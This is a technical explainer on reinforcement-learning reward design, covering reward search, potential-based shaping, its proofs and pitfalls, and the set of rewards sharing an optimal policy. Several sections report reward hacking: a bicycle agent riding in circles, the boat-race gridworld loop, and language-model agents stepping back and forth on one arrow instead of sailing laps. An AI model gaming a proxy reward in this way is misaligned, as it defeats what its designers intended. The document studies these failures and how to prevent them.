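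A planner with no limit on depth can have the same trouble if it sees the worm only when they share a cell. Singh and colleagues tested such an agent for lives of 10,000 steps. With a reward for eating alone, it ate 1.1 worms on average, because it got stuck when its model predicted worms wherever it had found them before. An agent moving at random ate 60.5. With a weight of 0.147 on eating and 0.989 on recency, the planner ate 408.7. This required a permanent change in its behaviour, since a bonus that only speeds up learning without changing the optimal policy, as shaping does, would have led it back to the policy that got stuck.

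The searches so far test each reward over many complete lives. Sorg, Singh and Lewis, in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, adjust the reward within a single life. Their method treats the reward weights θ as settings that determine the policy, since the planner turns rewards into actions. After each step, the agent updates

z ← βz + ∇ log μ(a), θ ← θ + ηrz.

Here μ(a) is the probability with which the planner chose the action it took, and the gradient ∇ gives the change in the weights that would have made that action more likely. The trace z adds up these changes, with older ones fading at a rate set by β. The designer's reward r is 1 when the agent eats a worm, so eating a worm makes recent choices more likely in future.

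They tested this on the worm grid for 5,000 steps, starting from a reward only for eating. Moves now failed one time in ten, and a planning depth of 6 was enough to see any worm, because this paper counts depth differently. All the agents kept learning about the grid, but at every depth below 6, those that also adjusted their reward ate more than those that kept it fixed. At depth 6, adjusting the reward didn't help. With a separate weight for every observation and action, agents of all depths approached the best possible rate of eating. With a few recency weights instead, agents that planned three to five steps ahead got there faster, but those with shorter horizons settled below it.

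### Tuned to one learner

If the best reward makes up for a learner's weaknesses, it may stop being the best when the learner changes. Sorg and colleagues, for example, had to repeat their search at each planning depth, and a planner that looks far enough ahead does not benefit from the recency reward. A designer who publishes [−0.05, −0.01, 1.0, 0.5] as the right reward for Hungry-Thirsty is also assuming Q-learning, its starting estimates and a life of 75,000 steps. The sparse reward is harder to learn from, but it represents what the designer wants regardless of the learner.

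Some evidence suggests that these rewards carry over to other environments. Sorg and colleagues gave a planner with a faulty model a penalty for entering places it predicted badly. They tuned the weights separately on two boards, one with a dark room where the agent couldn't tell two cells apart and one with a fan that blew it off course. With the dark-room weights, the agent ate 0.078 worms per step on the windy board, compared with 0.081 using the weights tuned for that board and 0.034 using a reward only for eating. But the planner was the same on both boards, so the objection about changing the learner still applies.

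Dabney and Barto did change the learning algorithm. They ran the winning reward from the 2009 Hungry-Thirsty search with SARSA, a close relative of Q-learning that learns the values of the policy it is following. They compared it with a simple handwritten reward of 1 for being sated and −0.1 otherwise, and with a reward they found by gradient ascent. In Hungry-Thirsty, the gradient reward came close to the other two but didn't beat either. On the boxes, it did best, with a total fitness of 13,833, against 13,374 for the reward from the exhaustive search and 11,847 for a simple handwritten reward. The exhaustive-search reward still had a modest advantage of about 13% over the handwritten one with the new learner. Booth and colleagues later tested more widely how well rewards work when the algorithm changes.

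### Evolving the reward

Trying every combination soon becomes impractical. Ten possible values for each of four numbers give 10,000 vectors, and a reward that also depends on the agent's position needs many more numbers. Niekum (2010), in *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, used genetic programming instead. Each candidate reward is a small program that computes a number from the state, and the next generation is built from the programs whose agents were fittest.

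In Hungry-Thirsty, a program that could read only hunger and thirst beat the best vector from the 2009 search. It had the same information but could produce values between the grid points of that search. A program that could also read the agent's coordinates did slightly better still, though it lagged until about the tenth generation. Niekum then added two or four irrelevant inputs, random whole numbers from 0 to 4, which slowed the search only a little.

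Niekum, Barto and Spector (2010), in *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search*, expect such a search to be especially useful when the environment varies from life to life, when it changes during a life, or when lives are short. W. Langdon, in a catalogue note on the paper, describes the gain as slight when the environment stays fixed and larger when it changes or lives are short. This fits the explanation from limited learning, since an agent with an ordinary reward has time to catch up when its environment is fixed and its life is long.

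### A reward with a pain signal

In *Exploration Through Introspection*, Petrowski and Gašić (2026) ran a larger search of this kind and included a changing environment. They tested 312,130 combinations of reward and learning settings in each of two seven-by-seven gridworlds, and scored each combination by the number of steps the agent spent on a food cell. In one world the food stays put for a life of 2,500 steps, and in the other it moves to a different corner every 1,250 steps during a life of 5,000.

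The agent's reward is a weighted sum of up to three parts, minus a weighted pain signal. One part is 1 on the food and 0 elsewhere, another compares the outcome with what the agent expected, and the third compares it with a fixed aspiration level. Pain is the agent's estimated probability that it is in a hidden "pain" state. The agent updates this estimate at each step based on whether the sum of the other parts is negative ("noxious") or not ("harmless"). Petrowski and Gašić used two versions, which they call normal and chronic pain. The table gives the average number of steps on the food for the best agent of each kind.

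| Parts of the reward | Pain | Food stays put | Food moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food only | None | 1,859 | 1,587 |
| | Normal | 2,280 | 3,102 |
| | Chronic | 2,266 | 4,143 |
| Food and expectation | None | 1,973 | 2,371 |
| | Normal | 2,296 | 3,814 |
| | Chronic | 2,295 | 4,215 |
| Aspiration only | None | 2,272 | 4,171 |
| | Normal | 2,269 | 4,173 |
| | Chronic | 2,270 | 4,178 |
| All three | None | 2,291 | 4,195 |
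| | Normal | 2,311 | 4,210 |
| | Chronic | 2,301 | 4,236 |

Petrowski and Gašić conclude that an agent learns better when it models its own aversive state, but their parameters suggest a simpler explanation. In the chronic version, a noxious step has probability 0.6 whether or not the agent is in pain, so the agent's observations carry no information about whether it is in pain. Pain persists with probability 0.8 and begins with probability 0.7, so the agent's estimate b that it is in pain stays at 0.78, the solution of b = 0.8b + 0.7(1 − b). Chronic pain is therefore a constant subtracted from every reward, and Petrowski and Gašić themselves compare it to the fixed aspiration level.

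Normal pain is also nearly constant when the reward has only the food part. That part is never negative, so every step counts as harmless and the estimate soon settles at about 0.05.

Lives have a fixed length here, so subtracting a constant doesn't change the optimal policy. But it makes the reward for an ordinary step negative, which drives exploration if the estimates start near zero, as the negative rewards for hunger did in 2009. The food-only agents without pain were the only ones that could never get a negative reward, and they did worst. The aspiration level already subtracts a constant, and adding pain to it made almost no difference.

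Using a pain estimate that responds to events helped little. Petrowski and Gašić tested all seven combinations of the three parts. When the food stayed put, normal pain never outperformed chronic pain by as much as 1%, and when the food moved, normal pain did worse than chronic pain in all seven combinations.

Which agent did best also depended on the learner's settings. With moving food and the food-only reward, the best agent with normal pain had a learning rate of 0.9, while the best with chronic pain had a learning rate of 0.1. When the food moved, the best and worst agents in the food-and-expectation group both had chronic pain.

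## Flags in a fixed order: rewarding subgoals without changing the optimal policy

Searching through thousands of rewards is expensive, and a designer who knows the steps of a task will usually just reward the agent for completing them. Suppose a goal cell pays 10 and ends the run, and a subgoal cell four steps before it pays 1 each time the agent enters. With γ = 0.95, an agent standing on the subgoal cell gets a return of 0.95³ × 10 = 8.57 if it walks to the goal. It can also step off the subgoal cell and back on for ever, earning 1 on every second step:

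0.95 + 0.95³ + 0.95⁵ + … = 0.95/(1 − 0.95²) = 9.74

The optimal policy therefore loops around the subgoal and never reaches the goal. Moving the goal closer changes this only if the goal is right next to the subgoal cell, since a goal two steps away is worth 9.5, less than the loop. The agent would walk four steps to the goal only if the designer cut the subgoal reward below 0.88, or below about 0.195 if γ is 0.99.

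### A bicycle and a boat race

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) quotes their account of an early failure. They rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but didn't penalise it for riding away, and it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. It could collect rewards on the half of each circle that led towards the goal without being penalised for riding back.

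Klassen reduces the problem to a row of four cells with a goal at the right-hand end. Each step gives a reward of −1, except the step into the goal, which gives 100, and rewards are not discounted. If the designer adds 3 for every step to the right between cells, such a step earns 2 and a step back still earns −1. Going right and back therefore earns 1, and the agent can repeat this until it has collected more than 100 without reaching the goal.

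The boat race is a gridworld version of a similar failure in a video game. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) introduced it in a set of small test environments for safety problems. The track is a ring of eight cells around a wall, and every second cell has an arrow pointing clockwise. The agent gets a reward of 3 when it enters an arrow cell in the direction of the arrow, and it loses 1 on every step. A run lasts 100 steps. The task metric, which the agent never sees, is its clockwise motion minus its counter-clockwise motion.

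An agent that sails laps earns 2 on each step onto an arrow and −1 on each step off it, the same sequence of rewards it would earn by stepping back and forth on a single arrow.

| Policy | Rewards, step by step | Total in 100 steps | Net clockwise moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sail laps | 2, −1, 2, −1, … | 50 | 100 |
| Step on and off one arrow | 2, −1, 2, −1, … | 50 | 0 |

In the boat race, the two policies tie at every discount factor, whereas looping was strictly better in the opening example. The policy a learner ends up with depends on which it finds first, and the loop involves only two cells.

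Leike and colleagues trained two deep reinforcement learning agents, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps in each of their environments. With some tuning, both learned to collect the visible reward quite well but did badly on the hidden metric in the environments where the two differ. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) reports the same exploit with PPO, another learning algorithm. An agent trained only on the arrow rewards discovers the loop, so the experimenters had to train on the hidden metric to get agents that sailed laps.

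In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) turned the board into text and had language models choose the moves. They trained Qwen2.5 models of four sizes on the arrow rewards, and all four ended up stepping back and forth on one arrow. For the two largest, the reward levelled off at about 22 and the hidden score ended near 0. Qwen3-235B-Thinking, a much larger model that they tested without further training, sailed laps and averaged 24.1 in reward and 48.4 on the hidden score.

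Çağatan and Zhao blame a failure of exploration, because the trained models find the loop at once and never try a lap. But trying a lap wouldn't have helped much, because test runs were limited to 50 steps, in which no policy can earn more than about 25. The model that sailed laps therefore earned hardly more than those that looped. (Çağatan and Zhao give the highest possible reward as about 50, which is right for runs of 100 steps.) A learner that explored both policies thoroughly would find that they earn the same reward.

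They also describe GPT-5-mini, without any training on the task, getting stuck moving back and forth between two cells from step 36 of a run. It continued even after its written reasoning included a description of the repetition. Its prompt described neither the goal nor the rewards, so this may have been confusion rather than pursuit of reward. Telling another model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, to complete laps raised its average hidden score from −9.1 to 22.0.

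### Taking the reward back

The bicycle agent could profit from circling because it kept its reward for approaching the goal when it rode away again. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, give a general way of taking such rewards back. The designer chooses a potential function Φ, which assigns a number to every state. Whenever the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives its ordinary reward plus

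F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

They prove that, for any Φ, the same policies are optimal with and without this extra reward.

To see why, take a run through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, and add up the extra rewards with their discounts:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) from the second, the γ²Φ(s₂) from the second cancels the matching term from the third, and so on. After T steps only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) remains. If γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded, γᵀΦ(s_T) goes to zero as T grows, and the total approaches −Φ(s₀).

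This total depends only on where the run starts, so every policy loses the same amount, Φ(s₀), and the ranking of policies from that state doesn't change. With shaping, the value of action a in state s is Q(s, a) − Φ(s), so the best action in each state also stays the same. Klassen points out that near-optimal policies remain near-optimal too, because a policy that was 0.1 short of the best return is still 0.1 short.

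In the opening example, let Φ be 1 on the subgoal cell and 0 everywhere else, and use F in place of the reward of 1 per entry. Entering the subgoal cell now pays 0.95 × 1 − 0 = 0.95, and leaving it costs 1. For an agent that starts there, the loop has the return

−1 + 0.95 × 0.95 − 0.95² + 0.95³ × 0.95 − … = −1.

After discounting, each reward for coming back exactly cancels the next penalty for leaving, so only the first penalty of 1 remains. An agent that walks to the goal also gets a penalty of 1 for leaving, so its return is 8.57 − 1 = 7.57. The subgoal rewards therefore lower both returns by exactly 1, and walking to the goal still gives a much higher one.

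The penalty for leaving the subgoal cell has to apply even when the agent leaves in the right direction, because otherwise the agent could again gain reward by looping back to the cell. For an agent that starts elsewhere, the 0.95 on arrival and the penalty of 1 a step later cancel after discounting, so the subgoal adds nothing to its return. It does give the agent earlier feedback, which can help it learn.

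In Klassen's row of cells, the potentials are 0, 3, 6 and 9 from left to right, and the goal's potential is also 9. A step to the right still earns 2, but a step back now earns −4, so the pair totals −2, the same as without the added rewards.

The boat race needs a different fix. Leike and colleagues remark that its reward is not potential-based, which explains why the agent can collect reward by stepping back and forth. However, a lap also ends in the cell where it began, so without discounting, any shaping from a potential on the cells adds up to zero over a lap as well. The reward for laps therefore has to be part of the task itself. Subtracting 3 whenever the agent leaves an arrow cell against the arrow would work, because stepping back and forth would then lose 2 per pair of steps, while a lap would still earn 4.

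### In what sense the form is necessary

Multiplying every reward by a positive number also preserves the optimal policies, and other changes can preserve them in particular tasks. Ng and colleagues still call the potential form necessary when the designer assumes nothing about the task, because any other extra reward can give a suboptimal policy the highest return in some task.

With γ below 1, if an extra reward on moves doesn't have the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), some task has two routes of equal length between the same two states on which the extra rewards have different discounted totals. (For a potential-based reward the totals must agree, because they depend only on the end points and the number of steps.) If the extra rewards give route A 0.3 more than route B, and the task's own rewards make B better by 0.2, the shaped agent takes A even though B is better in the original task.

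Some other bonuses are harmless too. In the opening example, a plain reward of 0.5 per entry makes the loop worth only 4.87, so an agent on the subgoal cell still walks to the goal. But to be sure of that, the designer has to know the discount factor, the distance and the size of the final reward, whereas a potential requires knowing only the discount factor.

### Four flags and a goal

Klassen's slides describe the gridworlds in which Ng and colleagues tested their method. The simpler one is a square board with the start and the goal in opposite corners. An attempted move succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise takes the agent in a random direction. Every step gives a reward of -1, and there is no discounting, so the value of a state is minus the expected number of steps to the goal.

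They chose the potential as a rough guess at that value. Away from the walls, the random moves cancel out on average, so an agent heading for the goal gets 0.8 cells closer per step. Their guess was therefore Φ₀(s) = −(distance to the goal)/0.8, with distance counted in horizontal and vertical moves. Eight cells from the goal, Φ₀ is −10. Moving one cell closer gives a shaping reward of 1.25 and a step reward of −1, for a total of 0.25, while moving one cell away gives a total of −2.25. They also tried a potential half as large and no shaping.

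In the other gridworld, the agent has to collect flags 1, 2, 3 and 4 in order and then go to the goal, G. The state records progress as the number of flags collected so far, n, and the potential can depend on it:

Φ₀(s) = −t × (5 − n − 0.5)/5

Here t is the estimated number of steps needed to reach G. The formula treats the trip as five stages of equal length, four to the flags and one to the goal, and assumes that the agent is halfway through the current stage. For illustration, suppose t = 40.

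| Flags collected | Φ₀ | Shaping reward for the next pickup or for reaching G |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −36 | 8 |
| 1 | −28 | 8 |
| 2 | −20 | 8 |
| 3 | −12 | 8 |
| 4 | −4 | 4 |
| Run over | 0 | – |

The agent earns a shaping reward only when it collects the next flag in the order. These rewards total 36 over any completed run, whatever its length or route, so the step cost still determines which policy is optimal. The agent can't earn more by looping around a flag, because it never loses a flag it has collected.

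Ng and colleagues compared the learning curves for Φ₀, for a more finely tuned potential Φ₁ and for no shaping. They report that potentials built from distances and from subgoals can shorten learning substantially. If the reward comes from a reward machine, which tracks progress through the steps, a program can compute a potential from the machine, so designers don't have to write one by hand.

### Why a good potential speeds learning

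The ideal potential is the true value function. In the corridor of five cells at γ = 0.9, the values are 0.81, 0.9 and 1 in the three ordinary cells and 0 at both ends. Using them as the potential gives these total rewards:

| Move | Original reward | Reward with shaping |
|---|---|---|
| Cell 1 to cell 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Cell 2 to cell 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Cell 3 to the goal | 1 | 0 |
| Cell 3 back to cell 2 | 0 | −0.19 |
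| Cell 2 back to cell 1 | 0 | −0.171 |
| Cell 1 to the dead end | 0 | −0.81 |

Every optimal move now earns 0 and every other move earns a negative reward. An agent can choose correctly by looking only at the next reward, whereas before shaping it had to look three steps ahead from cell 1. A designer who knew these values wouldn't need to train an agent, so in practice the potential is an approximation.

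Laud and DeJong (2003), in *The Influence of Reward on the Speed of Reinforcement Learning*, make this idea precise by defining the reward horizon as the number of decisions an agent has to look ahead to tell reliably from the rewards which action is best. For a simple learning algorithm of their own, they prove that learning time grows exponentially with the reward horizon. Learning time also depends on the size of the region that a good policy visits, but not on the total number of states. Shaping helps by shortening the horizon, which is one with the shaping above.

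### A bonus that the agent collects only once

The flag world has no discounting, so its shaping amounts to a one-time bonus for each flag. With discounting, one-time bonuses are not potential-based, so they may change the optimal policy even if the state records whether the agent has collected them.

Suppose the agent gets a bonus b the first time it picks up coffee, and the state records whether it has coffee. When γ is below 1, a nonzero b cannot come from a potential Φ. If it did, every move that doesn't pick up the coffee would have to satisfy γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) = 0. If an agent without coffee steps from cell x to a neighbouring cell y and back, the first step requires Φ(x) = γΦ(y) and the second requires Φ(y) = γΦ(x). Then Φ(x) = γ²Φ(x), so Φ(x) must be 0. The same argument applies to an agent that has coffee. The potential is therefore 0 before and after the pickup, so b must be 0 too.

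The difference can change the optimal policy even when every successful run must include getting the coffee. Suppose one coffee machine is one step from the agent and nine steps from the office, and another is five steps from the agent and four from the office. Delivering the coffee gives a reward of 10, and γ = 0.95.

| Route | Total steps | Return without bonus | With a one-time bonus of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
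| Near machine | 10 | 6.30 | 8.30 |
| Far machine | 9 | 6.63 | 8.26 |

The route past the far machine is shorter, but the near machine provides the bonus four steps sooner. Any bonus above 1.79 makes the longer route optimal.

With a potential of 1 for having coffee, the agent receives a shaping reward of 0.95 at the pickup. Each later step on which it still has the coffee gives −0.05, since 0.95 × 1 − 1 = −0.05, and the step that ends the run gives −1. Getting the coffee early brings the 0.95 forward but also means more steps at −0.05. The discounted shaping rewards sum to zero on both routes, so the agent takes the shorter one.

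### A safe reward for quenching thirst

In Hungry-Thirsty, a reward of 0.5 for every step on which the agent is hungry but not thirsty kept it at the water when the food was nine moves away. A potential encourages drinking without this risk. Let Φ be φ when the agent is not thirsty and 0 when it is. There are four possible transitions:

| Before the step | After the step | Extra reward | With φ = 1 and γ = 0.99 |
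|---|---|---|---|
| Thirsty | Not thirsty | γφ | 0.99 |
| Not thirsty | Thirsty | −φ | −1 |
| Not thirsty | Not thirsty | −(1 − γ)φ | −0.01 |
| Thirsty | Thirsty | 0 | 0 |

An agent that drinks once and then stays at the water, never becoming thirsty again, receives 0.99 followed by −0.01 on every later step. The later penalties have a discounted total of −0.99, which cancels the initial reward. An agent that shuttles between food and water also nets zero from these rewards. The choice between the two policies therefore depends only on the sparse reward for being sated, which favours shuttling at any distance and for any φ.

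The penalty for each step the agent stays free of thirst is easy to forget. At γ = 0.99 it is a hundredth of φ, and leaving it out makes little difference. At γ = 0.5 it is half of φ. Without it, an agent that never leaves the water would keep the bonus for its first drink, while an agent that goes to eat would lose that bonus when it gets thirsty.

No reward vector [a, b, c, d] can express this shaping, because the vector depends only on the agent's condition at one moment. It would give the same reward for two steps that both end without thirst, whether the agent had just drunk or was already not thirsty. The shaping has to add 0.99 in the first case and subtract 0.01 in the second. The people who wrote vectors for Booth and colleagues' study therefore couldn't have used this shaping.

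### What happens when a run ends

In the proof, the run never ends, so the last term, γᵀΦ(s_T), goes to zero. If the run stops after T steps, that term stays in the return, and the agent can gain by ending in a state with high potential.

Suppose the dead end in the corridor has a potential of 2 and every other cell has 0. With γ = 0.9, stepping into the dead end from cell 1 gives a shaping reward of 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, while walking to the goal gives a discounted return of 0.81. The theorem still holds, but it treats the end of a run as a state that the agent occupies for ever. In that state, the shaping would subtract 0.2 on every further step, for a discounted total of −1.8, which cancels the 1.8. The program stops when the run ends, so the agent never receives these penalties.

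*Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020) suggests setting the potential of every final state to zero. Klassen states the same condition for tasks without discounting. In those tasks, any other value works equally well if all final states share it, so a potential of 9 at the goal did not change the optimal policy in his row of cells.

Time limits can cause the same problem. A Hungry-Thirsty run stops after 200 steps, and an agent that isn't thirsty then keeps 0.99²⁰⁰φ, or about 0.13φ, that it should have lost. Without discounting, it would keep all of φ. The designer can fix this by subtracting the agent's remaining potential from its reward on the last step.

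### A potential is a first guess

For a learner that stores its estimates in a table, shaping with a potential has the same effect as changing the starting estimates. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proves this by comparing a Q-learner that receives the shaping reward with one that instead starts with each estimate raised by the potential of its state.

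Suppose both have the same experience, moving from s to s′ with action a and reward r. The shaped learner corrects its estimate in proportion to the error

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a).

For the other learner, Φ(s′) is already part of its estimates at s′, and Φ(s) is part of its estimate at s. Its error is

r + γ maxₐ′ [Q(s′, a′) + Φ(s′)] − [Q(s, a) + Φ(s)],

which is the same number. Both learners therefore make the same correction, and by induction their estimates always differ by exactly Φ(s). This difference is the same for all actions in a state, so a learner that picks the action with the highest estimate, with or without occasional random moves, behaves identically in both cases. Wiewiora extends the result to SARSA and related methods. He concludes that with a table one should simply set the starting estimates and forget about shaping rewards. When states are continuous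 and the learner can't store a separate estimate for each, shaping may still be useful.

The equivalence explains why learners in Singh and colleagues' search did better when hunger had a negative reward. Subtracting 0.05 from every reward at γ = 0.99 is the same as shaping with a constant potential of 5, because 0.99 × 5 − 5 = −0.05. A learner whose estimates start near zero on [−0.05, −0.05, 0.95, 0.95] therefore behaves like one that learns from the sparse reward [0, 0, 1, 1] with all its estimates starting near 5, and those high estimates make it explore.

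A potential can therefore also slow learning, even though it never changes the optimal policy. Wiewiora cites earlier results showing that, in tasks where the agent has to reach a goal, the time to first reach it can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions if the starting estimates are too low, but grows only polynomially if they are too high and moves always succeed. A designer unsure of a subgoal's value does better to guess high across the whole board than to guess low.

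### Advice that changes during learning

To choose a potential, a person must assign a number to every state, and people often find it easier to give direct advice, such as "go right or down". Rewarding the agent for following the advice carries the same risk as rewarding it for riding towards the goal. One way to avoid this is to have the agent learn a potential from the advice while it learns the task.

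Devlin and Kudenko showed in 2012 that the potential can change during a run without changing the optimal policy if the shaping reward is γΦₜ₊₁(s′) − Φₜ(s), with each potential evaluated when the agent arrives in that state. The terms then cancel along the run as before.

Harutyunyan and colleagues built on this in 2015 with dynamic potential-based advice, in which the potential depends on the action as well as the state. The agent learns this potential as it would a value function, using the advice rewards with their signs reversed. They claimed that the method doesn't change the optimal policy if the potential starts at zero.

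Behboudian and colleagues found the mistake. After the terms cancel, what remains is −Φₜ(s, a), the negative of the current potential, and not the initial potential of zero. This term differs between actions, so it can change which action looks best. Once the agent has learned the potential, γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) equals the advice reward on average. The method therefore adds the advice to the task's rewards, which it was supposed to avoid.

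One demonstration of the failure used a two-by-two grid with γ = 0.3. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the run, while a bad adviser gives a reward of 1 for each move away from the goal. An agent next to the goal therefore earns 1 whether it enters the goal or steps away, but if it steps away it can earn more later. Agents using the 2015 method never settled on the optimal policy, even with more exploration.

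The obvious correction is to add Φₜ(s, a) back when the agent compares its actions. With this correction, the agents found the optimal policy despite the bad advice, but when the advice was good, they learned more slowly than agents with no advice. Good advice makes the potential increasingly negative during learning. The correction uses the potential's latest value, while the rewards so far contain earlier, less negative values, so the agent ends up avoiding the advised moves.

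Behboudian and colleagues' own fix leaves the task's reward unchanged. Their agent learns the task's values from the task's rewards and stores the value of following the advice in a separate table. It chooses moves by adding the two, with a weight on the advice that falls to zero over a fixed number of runs. The agent found the optimal policy under bad advice, and good advice sped up learning, slightly on the two-by-two grid and more clearly on a 20-by-20 grid and a pole-balancing task.

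The guarantee is plausible because the agent eventually ignores the advice. How much the advice helps depends on how quickly it fades. On the two-by-two grid, the best results came from fading bad advice over 5 runs and good advice over 50. Unlike most designers, the experimenters knew which advice was good.

### Subgoals supplied by people

In *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Okudo and Yamada asked people for subgoals because naming a few places on a good route is easier than steering the agent or assigning a number to every state. They tested the method on a grid of four connected rooms, a pinball task and a pick-and-place task.

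Their potential depends on which subgoals the agent has reached during the run, just as the potential in the flag world depends on the number of flags. If the learner's state doesn't include this progress, the potential of a cell changes over time, and Devlin and Kudenko's version of the guarantee applies. In the four rooms, a naive potential that marks the subgoal states did worst.

Wiewiora's equivalence suggests a reason. Giving a subgoal cell a potential of 1 is the same as starting the estimates for all moves from that cell at 1 and those elsewhere at 0. With a learning rate of 0.5 and γ = 0.95, the first step onto the subgoal raises the estimate for that move from 0 to 0.475. On the far side, every estimate is 0 until the agent tries a move back to the subgoal, which raises the estimate for that move too. The agent then prefers to return, and it wastes time around the subgoal until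 the high estimates there have fallen. A potential that stays high after the agent has reached the subgoal doesn't give it this reason to go back.

More recent work applies subgoals outside gridworlds. *Learning with Expert Abstractions for Efficient Multi-Task Continuous Control* (2025) starts from an expert-written, simplified model of the task. A planner uses this model to choose the next subgoal, and the model also provides shaping rewards for a policy that learns to reach the subgoals it is given. Earlier methods that used expert knowledge in this way mostly dealt with gridworlds and needed further training for each new task. Choosing subgoals while the agent is running is meant to avoid that training.

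## A three-cell corridor: all the rewards that share one optimal policy

Shaping with a potential turns one reward into many others with the same optimal policies, but it doesn't produce all such rewards. In a small enough world, one can work out every reward that makes a chosen policy optimal. One example is a corridor of three cells, L, M and R, from left to right. The agent steps left or right, and a step into the wall at either end leaves it where it is. After every step, including a step into a wall, it earns r_L, r_M or r_R for the cell it is in. The run never ends, and the designer wants the agent always to go right.

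An agent that always goes right soon reaches R and then earns r_R on every step. Its values are

V(R) = V(M) = r_R/(1 − γ), V(L) = r_M + γr_R/(1 − γ).

The policy is optimal if the agent can't gain in any cell by stepping left once and then going right again.

In R, a step left gives r_M now and puts the agent in M, which has the same value as R. Going right is at least as good if r_R ≥ r_M.

In L, a step left gives r_L and leaves the agent in L. Going right is at least as good if V(L) ≥ r_L + γV(L), which is the same as r_L ≤ (1 − γ)V(L), or

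r_L ≤ (1 − γ)r_M + γr_R.

Stepping left from M is worth r_L + γV(L). By the condition for L, this is at most V(L), which is at most V(R) when r_R ≥ r_M. M therefore adds no further condition.

The limit on r_L is a weighted average of r_M and r_R, with more weight on r_R when the agent is more far-sighted (higher γ). Take the rewards [r_L, r_M, r_R] = [0.5, 0, 1]. At γ = 0.9 the limit is 0.9, so r_L is low enough, and staying in L forever is worth 5 while walking to R is worth 9. At γ = 0.4 the limit is 0.4, so r_L is too high, and staying in L is worth 0.83 while walking to R is worth only 0.67.

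The reward [0, 0, 0] satisfies both conditions at every discount factor, but only because it makes every policy optimal, including always going left. A designer who wants the agent to go right needs both conditions to hold strictly. With [0, 1, 1], for example, an agent in R can step back to M without losing any reward.

Adding a constant to all three rewards, or multiplying them by a positive number, changes neither condition. We can therefore rewrite any reward with r_R > r_M so that the reward is 0 for M and 1 for R. For instance, [2, 3, 5] becomes [−1, 0, 2] after subtracting 3, and [−0.5, 0, 1] after halving. Only the reward for L, which we call x, can still vary. Going right is the only optimal policy exactly when x < γ, so at γ = 0.9 both [0.89, 0, 1] and [−1000, 0, 1] make it the only optimal policy.

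### The cone of correct rewards

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, described all the rewards that make a given policy optimal in any finite Markov decision process. The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, an introductory article, prints their condition. For the corridor it becomes

(P_right − P_left)(I − γP_right)⁻¹ r ⪰ 0.

Here r is the column of the three rewards. P_right is a table with a row for each cell, and the row gives the probability of ending up in each cell after a step right. P_left does the same for a step left. I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The inverse is equal to the sum

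I + γP_right + γ²P_right² + …,

so each of its rows counts the discounted visits to each cell by an agent that starts in a particular cell and always goes right. From L at γ = 0.9, these are 1 visit to L, 0.9 to M and 8.1 to R. Multiplying the visits by the rewards gives the values of the policy. The difference P_right − P_left then compares the value of the cell to the right with that of the cell to the left, and the sign ⪰ 0 requires every entry of the result to be at least zero. With more than two actions, there is one such condition for each alternative to the policy's own action.

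Ng and Russell reward the agent for the state it is in, not the one it enters. Oh's lecture slides, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that the condition then involves only next states, because the reward for the current state is the same whichever action the agent takes and so drops out of the comparison. In the corridor, switching from rewarding the state entered to rewarding the current state only delays every reward by one step and adds a first reward that no policy can influence.

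At γ = 0.9, the product of the matrices is:

| Cell | Weight on r_L | Weight on r_M | Weight on r_R |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | −1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| M | −1 | −0.9 | 1.9 |
| R | 0 | −1 | 1 |

The rows for L and R are the two conditions derived above, and the row for M is their sum. The weights in each row add up to zero, so adding the same constant to every reward makes no difference.

If two rewards satisfy linear conditions of this kind, so do their sum and any positive multiple of either, which means a designer can mix two correct rewards in any positive proportions and get another correct one. Such a set of rewards is called a convex cone, and a linear program can search it efficiently. The two inequalities for the shuttling policy in Hungry-Thirsty are also linear in a, b, c and d, so the reward vectors that favour shuttling form a cone too.

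The cone is specific to one environment and one discount factor, because the matrices depend on both. At γ = 0.4, for example, the row for L becomes −1, 0.6, 0.4, which excludes the reward [0.5, 0, 1].

### The same best policy, but a different ranking

Two rewards can have the same optimal policy but rank the other policies differently. The table gives the returns of three policies for an agent that starts in M, with γ = 0.9.

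| Policy | Return with [0.85, 0, 1] | Return with [0, 0, 1] |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 10 | 10 |
| Always left | 8.5 | 0 |
| Right from M, left from R | 5.26 | 5.26 |

The difference matters for a learner that doesn't reach the optimal policy. Under [0.85, 0, 1], a learner that alternates between M and R would increase its return by staying in L instead, but under [0, 0, 1] it would earn nothing there.

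Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call two rewards hackable if some change of policy raises the return under one and lowers it under the other. The return is a sum of rewards weighted by discounted visits, so it is linear in the visits. They use this to prove that, if the agent may use any policy, including random ones, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same return. Unhackability is a demanding standard because it also rules out reversals between policies that no sensible learner would try.

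### Which changes are safe

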